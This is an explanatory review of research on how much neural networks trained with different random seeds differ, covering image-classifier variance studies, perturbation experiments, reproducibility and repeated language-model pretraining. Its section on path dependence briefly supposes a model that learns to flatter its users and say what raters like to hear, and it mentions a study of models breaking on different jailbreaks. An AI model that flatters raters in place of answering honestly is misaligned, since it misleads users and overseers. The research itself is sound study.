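Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. For some scores, which compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, the score expected by chance rises with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Brbić asks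 why two random, untrained models should show any similarity at all in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where she works.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their pictures, recomputed the score each time, and counted only similarity well above the shuffled results. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. With a widely used score for overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues call their result a refinement of the hypothesis, and Brbić reports that the original researchers responded constructively.

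Other critics object to the idea itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to converge to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a correlation between two networks can't establish what either represents.

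That last objection matters most for predicting behaviour. One network might recognise skin cancer by the spot and another by the ink doctors use to mark it. As long as doctors mark the cancerous spots, both networks will group the same photographs together and look very similar on a nearest-neighbour score, but they will disagree when a cancerous spot is unmarked. Similar representations make similar behaviour more likely, but checking it still requires a test on inputs where the two models could differ.

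### Does the early course of training decide the outcome?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, use "path dependence" to mean how strongly a model's final behaviour depends on the details of its training. They care most about behaviour outside the training data. For example, a model trained on human ratings might learn to answer honestly or to say what raters like to hear, and both can get nearly the same ratings.

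Path dependence might be high for several reasons. What a network learns early can keep it from learning alternatives. For example, a network that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them makes few mistakes on its training photographs, so it has little error left from which to learn the shape of a cow. Some abilities also have parts that are useless until all of them are in place, so a network may acquire such an ability only if it happens to learn the parts in a helpful order. Finally, there may be several stable ways to organise the same knowledge, with no easy route to another once training has settled on one.

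Path dependence may be low because the data favour one solution so strongly that every run eventually finds it. Late in training, some networks switch rather suddenly from memorised answers to a general rule. This change, called grokking, could erase whatever the early steps had built. A network with billions of weights may also have many low-error routes from one solution to another, so a poor start need not trap it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which small language models learned in a regular order, first pairs of neighbouring tokens, then longer sequences, then more complex patterns.

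Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe a theory in which the order of learning plays no part. In singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, the most probable solution after m training examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

m × ℓ + λ × ln m

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complicated one, but a λ that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, its extra errors add 10 and its simplicity saves 69, so the simple solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the errors add 100 and the simplicity saves only 92, so the complicated one is more probable. If training worked like this, developers could predict the result from the data and the architecture alone, except where two solutions were nearly tied. But the theory describes Bayesian inference, an idealised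 way of learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights.

If path dependence is high, one company could end up with an honest model while another, using almost the same recipe, ends up with one that flatters its users. Tests of one model would be weak evidence about the other, and the companies would have to match their procedures in fine detail to get the same dispositions. But a check halfway through training would be quite informative, because the dispositions the model had by then would probably last.

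If path dependence is low, testing one training run gives good evidence about the next, and small differences between companies matter less. But consistent models may still behave badly, since they might all learn to flatter. Checking a model halfway through training would also be less useful, because later training could replace what it had learned by then.

These two kinds of consistency, between runs and over time, can occur together, since every run might settle early and on the same thing. Path dependence probably also varies with the training method and between abilities within the same model. Every run of a large language model has to learn grammar, because grammar mistakes raise the loss in nearly every sentence. Far fewer training texts may bear on how the model should respond to an unusual request, so two runs have more room to differ there.

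## Experiments that retrain small networks with one thing changed

The most direct way to learn how much two runs of the same training recipe differ is to run it many times. Nobody can afford to do that with a large language model, so the best statistics come from small image classifiers, some of which train in under a minute. Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. Networks this small may not be a reliable guide to large ones, but they let researchers change one thing at a time and measure the effect.

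### Lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. The average network got 90.02 percent of the test images right, the worst 89.01 percent and the best 90.83 percent. Changing only the seed produced this 1.8-point gap, and computer-vision researchers would often treat a gain of that size as publishable. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation typically span about 1.8 points, so the extremes are less surprising than they look.

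A seed might score highest because it is intrinsically better, as Picard concluded, or because its network happened to suit those particular test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tried to separate the two explanations using 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the networks with zero epochs are untrained and their accuracy is no better than chance.

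| Epochs of training | Standard deviation of accuracy | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. They did after short training, but hardly at all after 64 epochs. Among the 64-epoch runs, the quarter that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half was not above average on the second. A developer who trains this network a thousand times and keeps the highest scorer therefore gains almost no accuracy on new images. Some of the spread in Picard's 30-second runs may have reflected real differences in quality, since Jordan's shorter runs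 did differ, but Picard did not check the winning seeds on fresh images.

### The independent-errors formula

If no run is better than another, why do their scores differ? Jordan's explanation is that each run gets a slightly different set of hard images wrong, almost as if it had tossed a weighted coin for each one. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. If the coin tosses are independent, then

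variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × Σᵢ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

An image adds nothing to the sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong, and adds the most, 0.25, if half the runs get it right.

If every run gets the same 9,000 images right on a 10,000-image test and has an independent 50 percent chance on each of the other 1,000, average accuracy is 95 percent. The number of correct images has a variance of 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so the standard deviation is about 16 images, or 0.16 percentage points. Nearly all the runs would score between 94.5 and 95.5 percent. But any two runs would disagree on about 500 images, or 5 percent of the test, because there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of them gets each uncertain image right.

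The real networks behaved almost exactly this way. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of the networks and another by 60.7 percent. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97 percent of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83 percent did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two points.

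If some runs were really better than others, they would tend to be right on many images together, and the scores would spread out more than independent coin tosses allow. The measured variance is 0.149² = 0.0222 squared points, and the formula accounts for 0.145² = 0.0210. The remaining 0.0012 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, which is Jordan's estimate of how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. This remaining variance is about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set. After only four epochs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.52 points, so briefly trained networks do differ in quality.

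### Why two runs disagree about as often as they are wrong

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the students found the same inputs hard. Similarly, the same images are hard for all of Jordan's networks. The independence in Jordan's result is between images, so knowing that a run gets one hard image wrong barely helps predict whether it gets another one wrong.

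The rate at which two runs disagree follows from a pattern that Yiding Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021. Among images that 90 percent of runs call "cat" and 10 percent call "dog", about 90 percent are cats. If the two percentages match at every level of agreement, the runs are called calibrated as a group.

On these images, a randomly chosen run calls a cat "dog" 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of the time and a dog "cat" another 9 percent, so it is wrong 18 percent of the time. The chance that one of two randomly chosen runs says "cat" and the other "dog" is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, also 18 percent. The two rates are also equal for any other split of the votes and for more than two classes. So the average disagreement rate between two runs equals their average error rate.

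In one of Jordan's experiments, pairs of networks with unrelated seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent of test images, close to the 5.6 percent error rate of the main 64-epoch networks. As a rough rule, then, if a trained classifier is 95 percent accurate, a second training run would probably give a different answer to about one question in twenty. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well calibrated the classifiers are.

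For tasks with two classes, Jordan also proves that calibration determines how much scores vary between runs. If the true differences between runs are negligible, the variance is the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 10 percent, the standard deviation should be 0.22 points. Jordan made 511 two-class tasks by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and the formula explained 99.6 percent of the differences in variance among the tasks. A developer can therefore estimate the variation in scores after training only one network.

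The disagreement rate doesn't measure how confident each prediction is. A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the highest, so two runs can both report "cat" even if one scores it barely above "dog" and the other far above. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, argue that accuracy and disagreement both hide such differences, and they compare the whole distribution of gaps between the scores instead. These differences matter when a system acts on the confidence of a prediction, for example by sending doubtful cases to a person.

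### When some runs really are better

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that all seeds are about equally good. The first is unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of BERT, a language model from Google, 1,000 times each, which means training the already trained model further, here to judge whether two sentences say the same thing. The smaller version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true differences was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Keeping the best of several runs is therefore sensible for the larger model, but with the smaller one the best run is mostly just lucky.

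The second exception is distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is given later. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and tested them on five sets of images.

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation photographs | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble the original | 0.071 points |
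| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

About one in 50 pairs of runs should differ by more than a percentage point in accuracy on drawings, even though the runs are practically equal on ordinary photographs. No single run is best on every kind of unfamiliar image. Accuracy on drawings was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet and only weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures.

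Jordan could not explain why variation appears with the shift, but the pattern is what D'Amour and colleagues would expect from underspecification. Their figure for corrupted photographs was 2.4 points, much larger than any of these, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the kind of shift and the training recipe.

Two training recipes can have the same average accuracy but differ in how much their runs vary. Developers commonly flip and shift training images at random, a practice called data augmentation. When Jordan removed it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 87.5 percent. Removing 80 percent of the training images instead lowered accuracy by the same amount, but the runs without augmentation varied 3.5 times as much.

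### Starting weights or data order?

Researchers disagree about which of the random choices in training causes the differences between runs, and Jordan summarises the dispute. Stanislav Fort and colleagues (2019) found that starting weights mattered more than data order, at least when training took smaller steps than is ideal. Srinadh Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the starting weights made predictions more consistent and that fixing the data order had no effect. Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more than starting weights.

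Jordan wrote a training program with separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation. After 64 epochs, varying any one of these produced about as much variation between runs as varying all three. Varying only the starting weights, for example, gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for varying everything. If each source contributed its own share of the variation, fixing two of them would have removed most of it. After one epoch, fixing two did reduce the variance, but only by 25 to 40 percent.

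The effects of these sources of variation therefore aren't additive. Any one source can change the course of training, and the others then make little further difference. This may explain why the earlier studies disagreed, because a ranking of the sources based on short or slow training might not hold when training runs to completion. A developer who fixes the starting weights but lets the data order vary should therefore expect no more agreement between fully trained networks than one who fixes neither.

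In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen changed a single bit in the starting weights, the smallest change a computer can store, and found that the resulting networks disagreed as much as networks with different seeds. Jordan similarly multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. Calculating only the first training step with less precise numbers had a similar effect.

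The length of training matters here too. After short training, the altered pairs disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of images, compared with about 8.5 percent for pairs with different seeds. The effect of the tiny change takes time to reach full size, whereas networks with different seeds start with weights that are already far apart.

### Train, copy, perturb, continue

If one altered weight is enough, it is natural to ask when during training a network is this sensitive. Ordinary retraining can't show that, because new random choices arrive at every step. In their "butterfly effect" experiment, Kwok and colleagues removed all of them except one:

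1. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step.
2. They copied it and added a small random change to the weights of the copy.
3. They trained both networks to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and arithmetic that always rounded in the same way.
4. They mixed the two final sets of weights in 11 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measured the error of each mixture.

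The last step gives the loss barrier. If the two networks each have a loss of 0.13 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.13, the barrier is 1.0. A barrier near zero means that both networks ended training in the same region, where any mixture of them works about as well as either one.

As a control, the researchers ran the procedure without changing the copy, and the two networks came out identical. Any difference in the other experiments must therefore have come from the one deliberate change.

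At the start of training, a change of 0.01 percent of the size of the starting weights produced a large barrier. The same change applied 0.5 percent of the way through, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000, produced a much smaller one. Halfway through, it took a change of about 10 percent to make a difference. Using a wider network with fewer layers reduced the sensitivity, as did lengthening the warm-up, the opening period in which the training steps grow gradually to full size. Combining the two reduced it further, but the network was still sensitive at the very start.

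Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, independently ran a similar experiment. In the same type of 20-layer network, they found that training changed from sensitive to stable somewhere between steps 100 and 500, which fits the other result well. In VGG-16, the change came at about step 2,500. They measured both barriers and disagreement on test images, and the two followed the same pattern. The length of the sensitive period therefore depends on the architecture, but it ended early in both networks.

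After the sensitive start, training behaves less like a chaotic system such as the weather. Kwok and colleagues found that disturbances did not grow exponentially and that their initial size hardly mattered. In a simple chaotic system, a disturbance that started ten times as large would stay about ten times as large until it could grow no further. In their experiments, the curves for disturbances of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. They leave the mechanism open.

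### Why pretrained networks are steadier

Many developers start from a network that has already learned something else. Such a network begins well past the period in which small changes matter. Its weights already form a useful pattern, which further training mostly adjusts. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When the network was fully pretrained, changes of up to 1 percent at the start of fine-tuning produced barriers of practically zero.

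The two fine-tuned networks did not have the same weights, however. After a change of 0.001 percent, their weights ended up 39.4 units apart, and after a change a thousand times larger, 40.4 units apart. They had ended at different points within the same region. Networks with no barrier between them can still answer individual questions differently, so a shared starting model makes two results more alike but not identical.

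More pretraining does not always make a model more stable. For some language tasks, BERT models pretrained for 2,000,000 steps were more sensitive during fine-tuning than models pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, more sensitive when the researchers fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They speculate that long pretraining can fit a model too closely to its original data and leave it brittle.

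### Do networks forget their starting weights?

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. The study varied the size of the random starting weights over a 25-fold range and tested whether it still affected accuracy after training.

The effect of the starting weights' size depended on the training recipe. With the simplest training rule and small steps, networks that started with the smallest weights reached 85.0 percent accuracy on test images, while those that started with the largest reached 58.6 percent. Both had learned the training images almost perfectly, and extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs did not close the gap. Adam, a popular training rule that adapts the step for each weight separately, reduced the gap to 4.3 percentage points. With a standard, well-tuned recipe, accuracy was 94.2 percent whatever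 the starting size.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies a weight by roughly 1 − λη. Were nothing else acting, the fraction of the starting weight left after many steps would be about

exp(−λ × Ση)

where the sum runs over all the steps. In one setting λ × Ση was 0.94, which leaves 39 percent, and the gap in accuracy was still 17.4 points. With five times the decay it was 4.7, which leaves under 1 percent, and the gap fell below one point. The number of epochs matters only through this accumulated pull, which explains why very long training without it changed so little. The researchers present the formula as a guide drawn from simpler networks and do not claim to have proved it for these.

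But a trained network can still depend on which random weights it started with, even when their size no longer matters. Das and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten seeds at each size, so their measure can't show whether runs with the same score make different mistakes. Jordan's main recipe was close to their standard one, with a nine-layer network and equally strong weight decay, and its runs still made different mistakes. A good recipe can evidently make the average result insensitive to the starting point while individual answers still vary by chance.

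### Repeating a run bit for bit

The training of a small network can be repeated exactly. With all three seeds fixed, Jordan's program produced the same network every time, and the unperturbed control runs of the butterfly experiment also matched one another. Fixed seeds alone don't guarantee this, because rounding can still differ between runs. Deterministic routines prevent these differences by adding numbers in a set order, which can make some calculations wait.

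The single altered weight in the butterfly experiment was a smaller disturbance than the rounding differences that hardware ordinarily introduces. One addition that rounds differently in the first few training steps can therefore produce a network as different as a new seed would. A developer who fixes the seed but doesn't control the rounding may see no improvement in agreement between networks.

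In *Randomness in Neural Network Training: Characterizing the Impact of Tooling* (2022), Donglin Zhuang and colleagues examined how much training slows down when it is made fully deterministic. The slowdown varied greatly with the processor and the network's architecture, and in the worst cases training took several times as long. That is tolerable if a network trains in a minute, but it is a serious objection to deterministic training when a run occupies a data centre for months.

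Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, nevertheless argues that developers of advanced AI should make exact rebuilding possible. The idea comes from free software, where projects such as Debian try to ensure that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program, bit for bit, and can check that nobody has tampered with it. Hatta considers this difficult but not impossible for AI, and cites a method by Chen and colleagues that recorded the random choices of one training run and replayed them in the next. The method exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model.

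For large language models, the obstacles are greater. An outsider would need the same data, code, settings, software versions, type of processor and connections between processors, and enough money to train the model again. Current standards of openness don't require this much. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The Linux Foundation's framework is stricter and, at its highest level, requires the raw training data and the intermediate versions of the model. Hatta points out that even someone with all of these could not be sure of getting the same weights.

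## Language models pretrained more than once

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining costs too much to repeat thousands of times, but a few groups have pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights several times each.

### What a second run costs

Even a modest pretraining run takes a lot of computing time. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, which took almost three days on 16 GPUs, or 1,136 GPU-hours. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. By that rule, a model with 7 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1,100 times as long,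 or nine years on the same 16 GPUs.

A company that can afford a very large training run has little reason to repeat it, since the same money could pay for a better model. No developer appears to have published a second full pretraining run of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). University researchers face the same choice on a smaller scale. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained most of their models only once, because their experiments on models with 3 billion weights alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens.

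Most of the evidence therefore comes from four families of repeated runs. They are the MultiBERTs (Thibault Sellam and colleagues), the PolyPythias (Oskar van der Wal and colleagues), DataDecide (Ian Magnusson and colleagues), and a set of ten larger models (Lovish Madaan and colleagues).

| Family | Weights per model | Runs of each recipe | What changes between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | 110 million | 25 | Starting weights and data order |
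| PolyPythias (2025) | Five sizes, from 14 to 410 million | 10 | Starting weights and data order |
| DataDecide (2025) | Up to 1 billion | 3 for each of 25 text collections | Starting weights and data order |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Starting weights only |

The MultiBERTs are repeated pretraining runs of BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text and that developers usually fine-tune for a particular task. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) summarise research on families of BERT models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests. They report that changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on a task than changing the fine-tuning seed, but that measures of bias shifted with the pretraining seed.

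The PolyPythias continue a text, as chatbots do. For each size, the developers released 154 saved versions from different points in training, so researchers can follow the runs as they separate and come together. DataDecide tests whether developers can use small experiments to find the best training data. It treats the ranking by average over three seeds as correct, because a single run might put two collections in the wrong order. The ten models from Madaan and colleagues took the most computation to train. According to Chang and colleagues, each took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so training all ten on a single GPU would have taken about 17 years.

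### A distance between two sets of predictions

The disagreement rate counts only first choices, so it misses differences in the probabilities behind them. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the probabilities themselves. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of mismatch that appears in the formula for a language model's average loss. When two models p and q have read the same text, the divergence between their predictions is

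KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over many texts and over pairs of models with different seeds. The result is the expected divergence per token between two runs of one recipe.

Suppose that only two words, "mat" and "sofa", can come next. The table shows two pairs of models, with natural logarithms.

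| First model (mat, sofa) | Second model (mat, sofa) | KL divergence | Likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25 = 0.23 | "mat" for both |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.55 × log 1.22 + 0.45 × log 0.82 = 0.02 | "mat" for one, "sofa" for the other |

At temperature zero, both models in the first row would write "mat", while the models in the second row would write different words, even though the divergence in the first row is eleven times as large. Two models trained from different seeds can therefore have a low divergence and still produce different texts. A low divergence does imply that, over many random samples, the two models would choose any given word about as often as each other.

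Earlier researchers had mostly compared models trained from different seeds by the correlation between their predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues describe two cases in which correlation is misleading. Two untrained models both give every token nearly the same probability, but the small random differences between tokens in one model are unrelated to those in the other, so the correlation is close to zero. Two models that base their predictions only on how common each token is, and differ only in temperature, have an almost perfect correlation even though their probabilities differ.

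### Why seeds grow apart while they improve

Fehlauer and colleagues applied their measure to PolyPythias of all five sizes, using five seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of text set aside for testing. The seeds did not become steadily more alike. Their likeness went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | What the models have learned | Likeness between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
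| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of the text so far | Rises quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use the text so far, at first differently in each run | Falls quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | How to use the text so far, increasingly well | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

The first three phases pass quickly. These models reach step 2,000 after 4.2 billion tokens, about 1.4 percent of the way through training, according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025). Rivière and Trott tested how well the models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and found sudden changes at steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, the smallest model was nearly as good at this as at the end of training. Models trained from different seeds therefore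 diverge during the same period in which they begin to interpret words by their context.

The models' average error fell throughout training, so in the third phase they came closer to the true probabilities while moving away from one another. To see how this can happen, suppose two models start by making the same predictions regardless of the preceding text. One then learns which words tend to follow "New", and the other learns which tend to follow "according". Both have improved, but their predictions now differ after both words and will match again only when each has also learned the other's pattern. Two models with the lowest possible loss would have to agree, but models can move farther apart as they improve toward it.

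The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest mostly stopped becoming more alike after step 2,000 and finished training about as far apart as they had been before it began. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities. Their largest model had only 410 million weights, but Smith, Reddy and Schwab provide some evidence from a larger one in a conference talk, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*. They trained variants of a model with 1.7 billion weights, changing the starting weights, the data order or the portion of the data. The variants gave different probabilities but became more alike during training. Models therefore seem to reconverge at four times the size too, although nobody knows how similar two frontier models would become.

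The reconvergence begins at about the time induction heads form, but its cause is uncertain. These parts of the network find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it there, so after one mention of "Mrs Dalloway", the next "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes happen together. Other things are also changing in early training. For example, the learning steps are still growing to full size, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have produced some of the pattern.

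They found broadly the same phases when they had the models choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The MultiBERTs also diverged sharply and then slowly reconverged. It is unknown whether these models went through the two earlier phases, because the developers released no saved versions between the start and step 20,000.

### Names and nouns differ more than grammar

Divergence varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of word. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds made very similar predictions for common tokens and for function words, such as "the", "she", "of" and "must". Their predictions were less similar for content words (nouns, adjectives and verbs). For rare tokens, their predictions differed more than they had before training.

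Nouns were especially unstable. Even with 410 million weights, models trained from different seeds were no closer on nouns at the end of training than at the start, whether the nouns were singular, plural or proper names. They converged more on verbs, particularly simple forms such as "walk" and "walked". Among individual tokens, the divergence was more than 200 times as large for the word fragment "LEY" as for "ptions". Almost nothing but "ptions" makes sense after a beginning such as "assum", so any model that has learned English spelling will predict it.

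Function words are also common words, so Fehlauer and colleagues used a regression to separate the two effects and found support for both. The difficulty of predicting rare words can't alone account for the whole pattern. The seeds agreed strongly on tokens that were almost certain, but they diverged about as much on tokens to which a model gave a probability of nearly 50 percent as on those to which it gave less than 1 percent.

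Texts from two models trained with different seeds would probably differ little in grammar and more in names, subjects and details. This is an inference from the probabilities, since Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test whether the models had learned different facts. Their sample of text was also small and mostly English.

### How much benchmark scores depend on the seed

Developers usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that many of the small gains in these scores are due to chance. For models with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the random choice of starting weights or data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 percent. Scores varied even among runs that differed only in their starting weights.

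One reason is that models of this size can't do some tasks at all. Allen-Zhu gave them the birth years of three people, matched each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked when those other three were born. The models could only guess, which makes scores noisy. If every run has an independent one-in-three chance of getting each of 500 questions right, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 3 points, although neither run is better than the other.

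Chance can also affect what a model learns. Allen-Zhu describes training data with many one-step and three-step problems but none with two steps. After very long training, a model may suddenly learn to solve the three-step problems, but whether and when this happens is unpredictable. Two models trained with different seeds could then differ in a real ability, and testing them on more questions would not remove the difference.

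Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a language model learns better if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences of brackets. To measure how much the seed mattered, they took one recipe with 3 billion weights and trained models with and without this warm-up from three seeds, each with its own starting weights and data order. They also gave the models BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should prefer the correct sentence of a pair. One part covers words such as "ever", which fit in "nobody has ever left" but not in "somebody has ever left".

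| Score | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over general benchmarks, no warm-up | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change with warm-up | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Whole grammar test, no warm-up | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Change with warm-up | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Words such as "ever", no warm-up | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| Change with warm-up | +6.5 | −3.0 | +3.9 |

The gain on general benchmarks is convincing because it appeared with every seed and was more than three times the gap between the best and worst seeds. The effect on grammar is unconvincing because it varied by seed. A researcher might have concluded that the warm-up teaches grammar after training only from the third seed, or that it does slight harm after training only from the first. The warm-up also helped models recall a list of nouns from earlier in the text, but only with two of the three seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues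 think better recall explains the general gain. They base this on a pattern across many recipes, since these three pairs of runs would not be enough to establish it.

These figures are compatible with Allen-Zhu's warning because the average covers ten benchmarks, whose random ups and downs partly cancel. On one benchmark of elementary science questions, the three seeds without warm-up scored 32.0, 33.4 and 34.0, a range of two points. On the part of the grammar test about words such as "ever", the range was eight points.

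Some of the difference between two runs may depend on when training stops. In another run with 3 billion weights, the grammar score fell from 79.5 to 64.4 between 84 and 100 billion tokens, while the average on the general benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 59.1. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore averaged the scores in their main comparisons over six saved versions from the second half of each run. Even with this averaging, the grammar results changed direction between seeds.

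Average scores can stay similar even if the training text changes. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three text collections and trained a model with 400 million weights on each sample. Models whose samples came from the same collection differed little in accuracy. For a developer who cares only about average scores, a second run on similar data should therefore be about as good as the first.

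But models with similar scores can still behave differently on individual questions, as Jordan's image classifiers showed, and reusing the seed may not help much. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of models with 1 billion weights, using the same seed, data and code. The new models' pattern of refusals matched the original's only slightly better than the pattern of models pretrained with new seeds did. Rounding differences, which the seed doesn't control, may be the reason.

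### Do different seeds work the same way inside?

Two models might give similar answers by different methods. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal workings of four very small language models, which had 3 million weights each and differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Each model had 16 attention heads, the parts that let a language model use information from earlier tokens. For every head and every token in a sample of text, the method estimates whether small changes to the head that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting that token. If so, the head probably helps to predict it.

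This gives 16 numbers for each token. A program then draws all the tokens on a map, placing those with similar numbers close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as word beginnings, digits or repeated phrases, tended to fall in the same parts of the map for all four seeds. Wang and colleagues call the overall structure "remarkably similar", with some differences. The heads may have swapped places between seeds, but that would not affect the maps, because reordering two lists of numbers in the same way doesn't change the distance between them.

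The four models may be less alike than their maps. In the model that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, 95 percent of the variation among tokens lay along a single direction, which separates tokens that most heads help to predict from tokens that most heads make less likely. The models could share that broad distinction and still divide the work among their heads differently. They do share at least one mechanism, since earlier research found induction heads in all four.

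For larger models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an analysis tool that itself needs training. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal numbers from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as percent signs or adverbs like "often".

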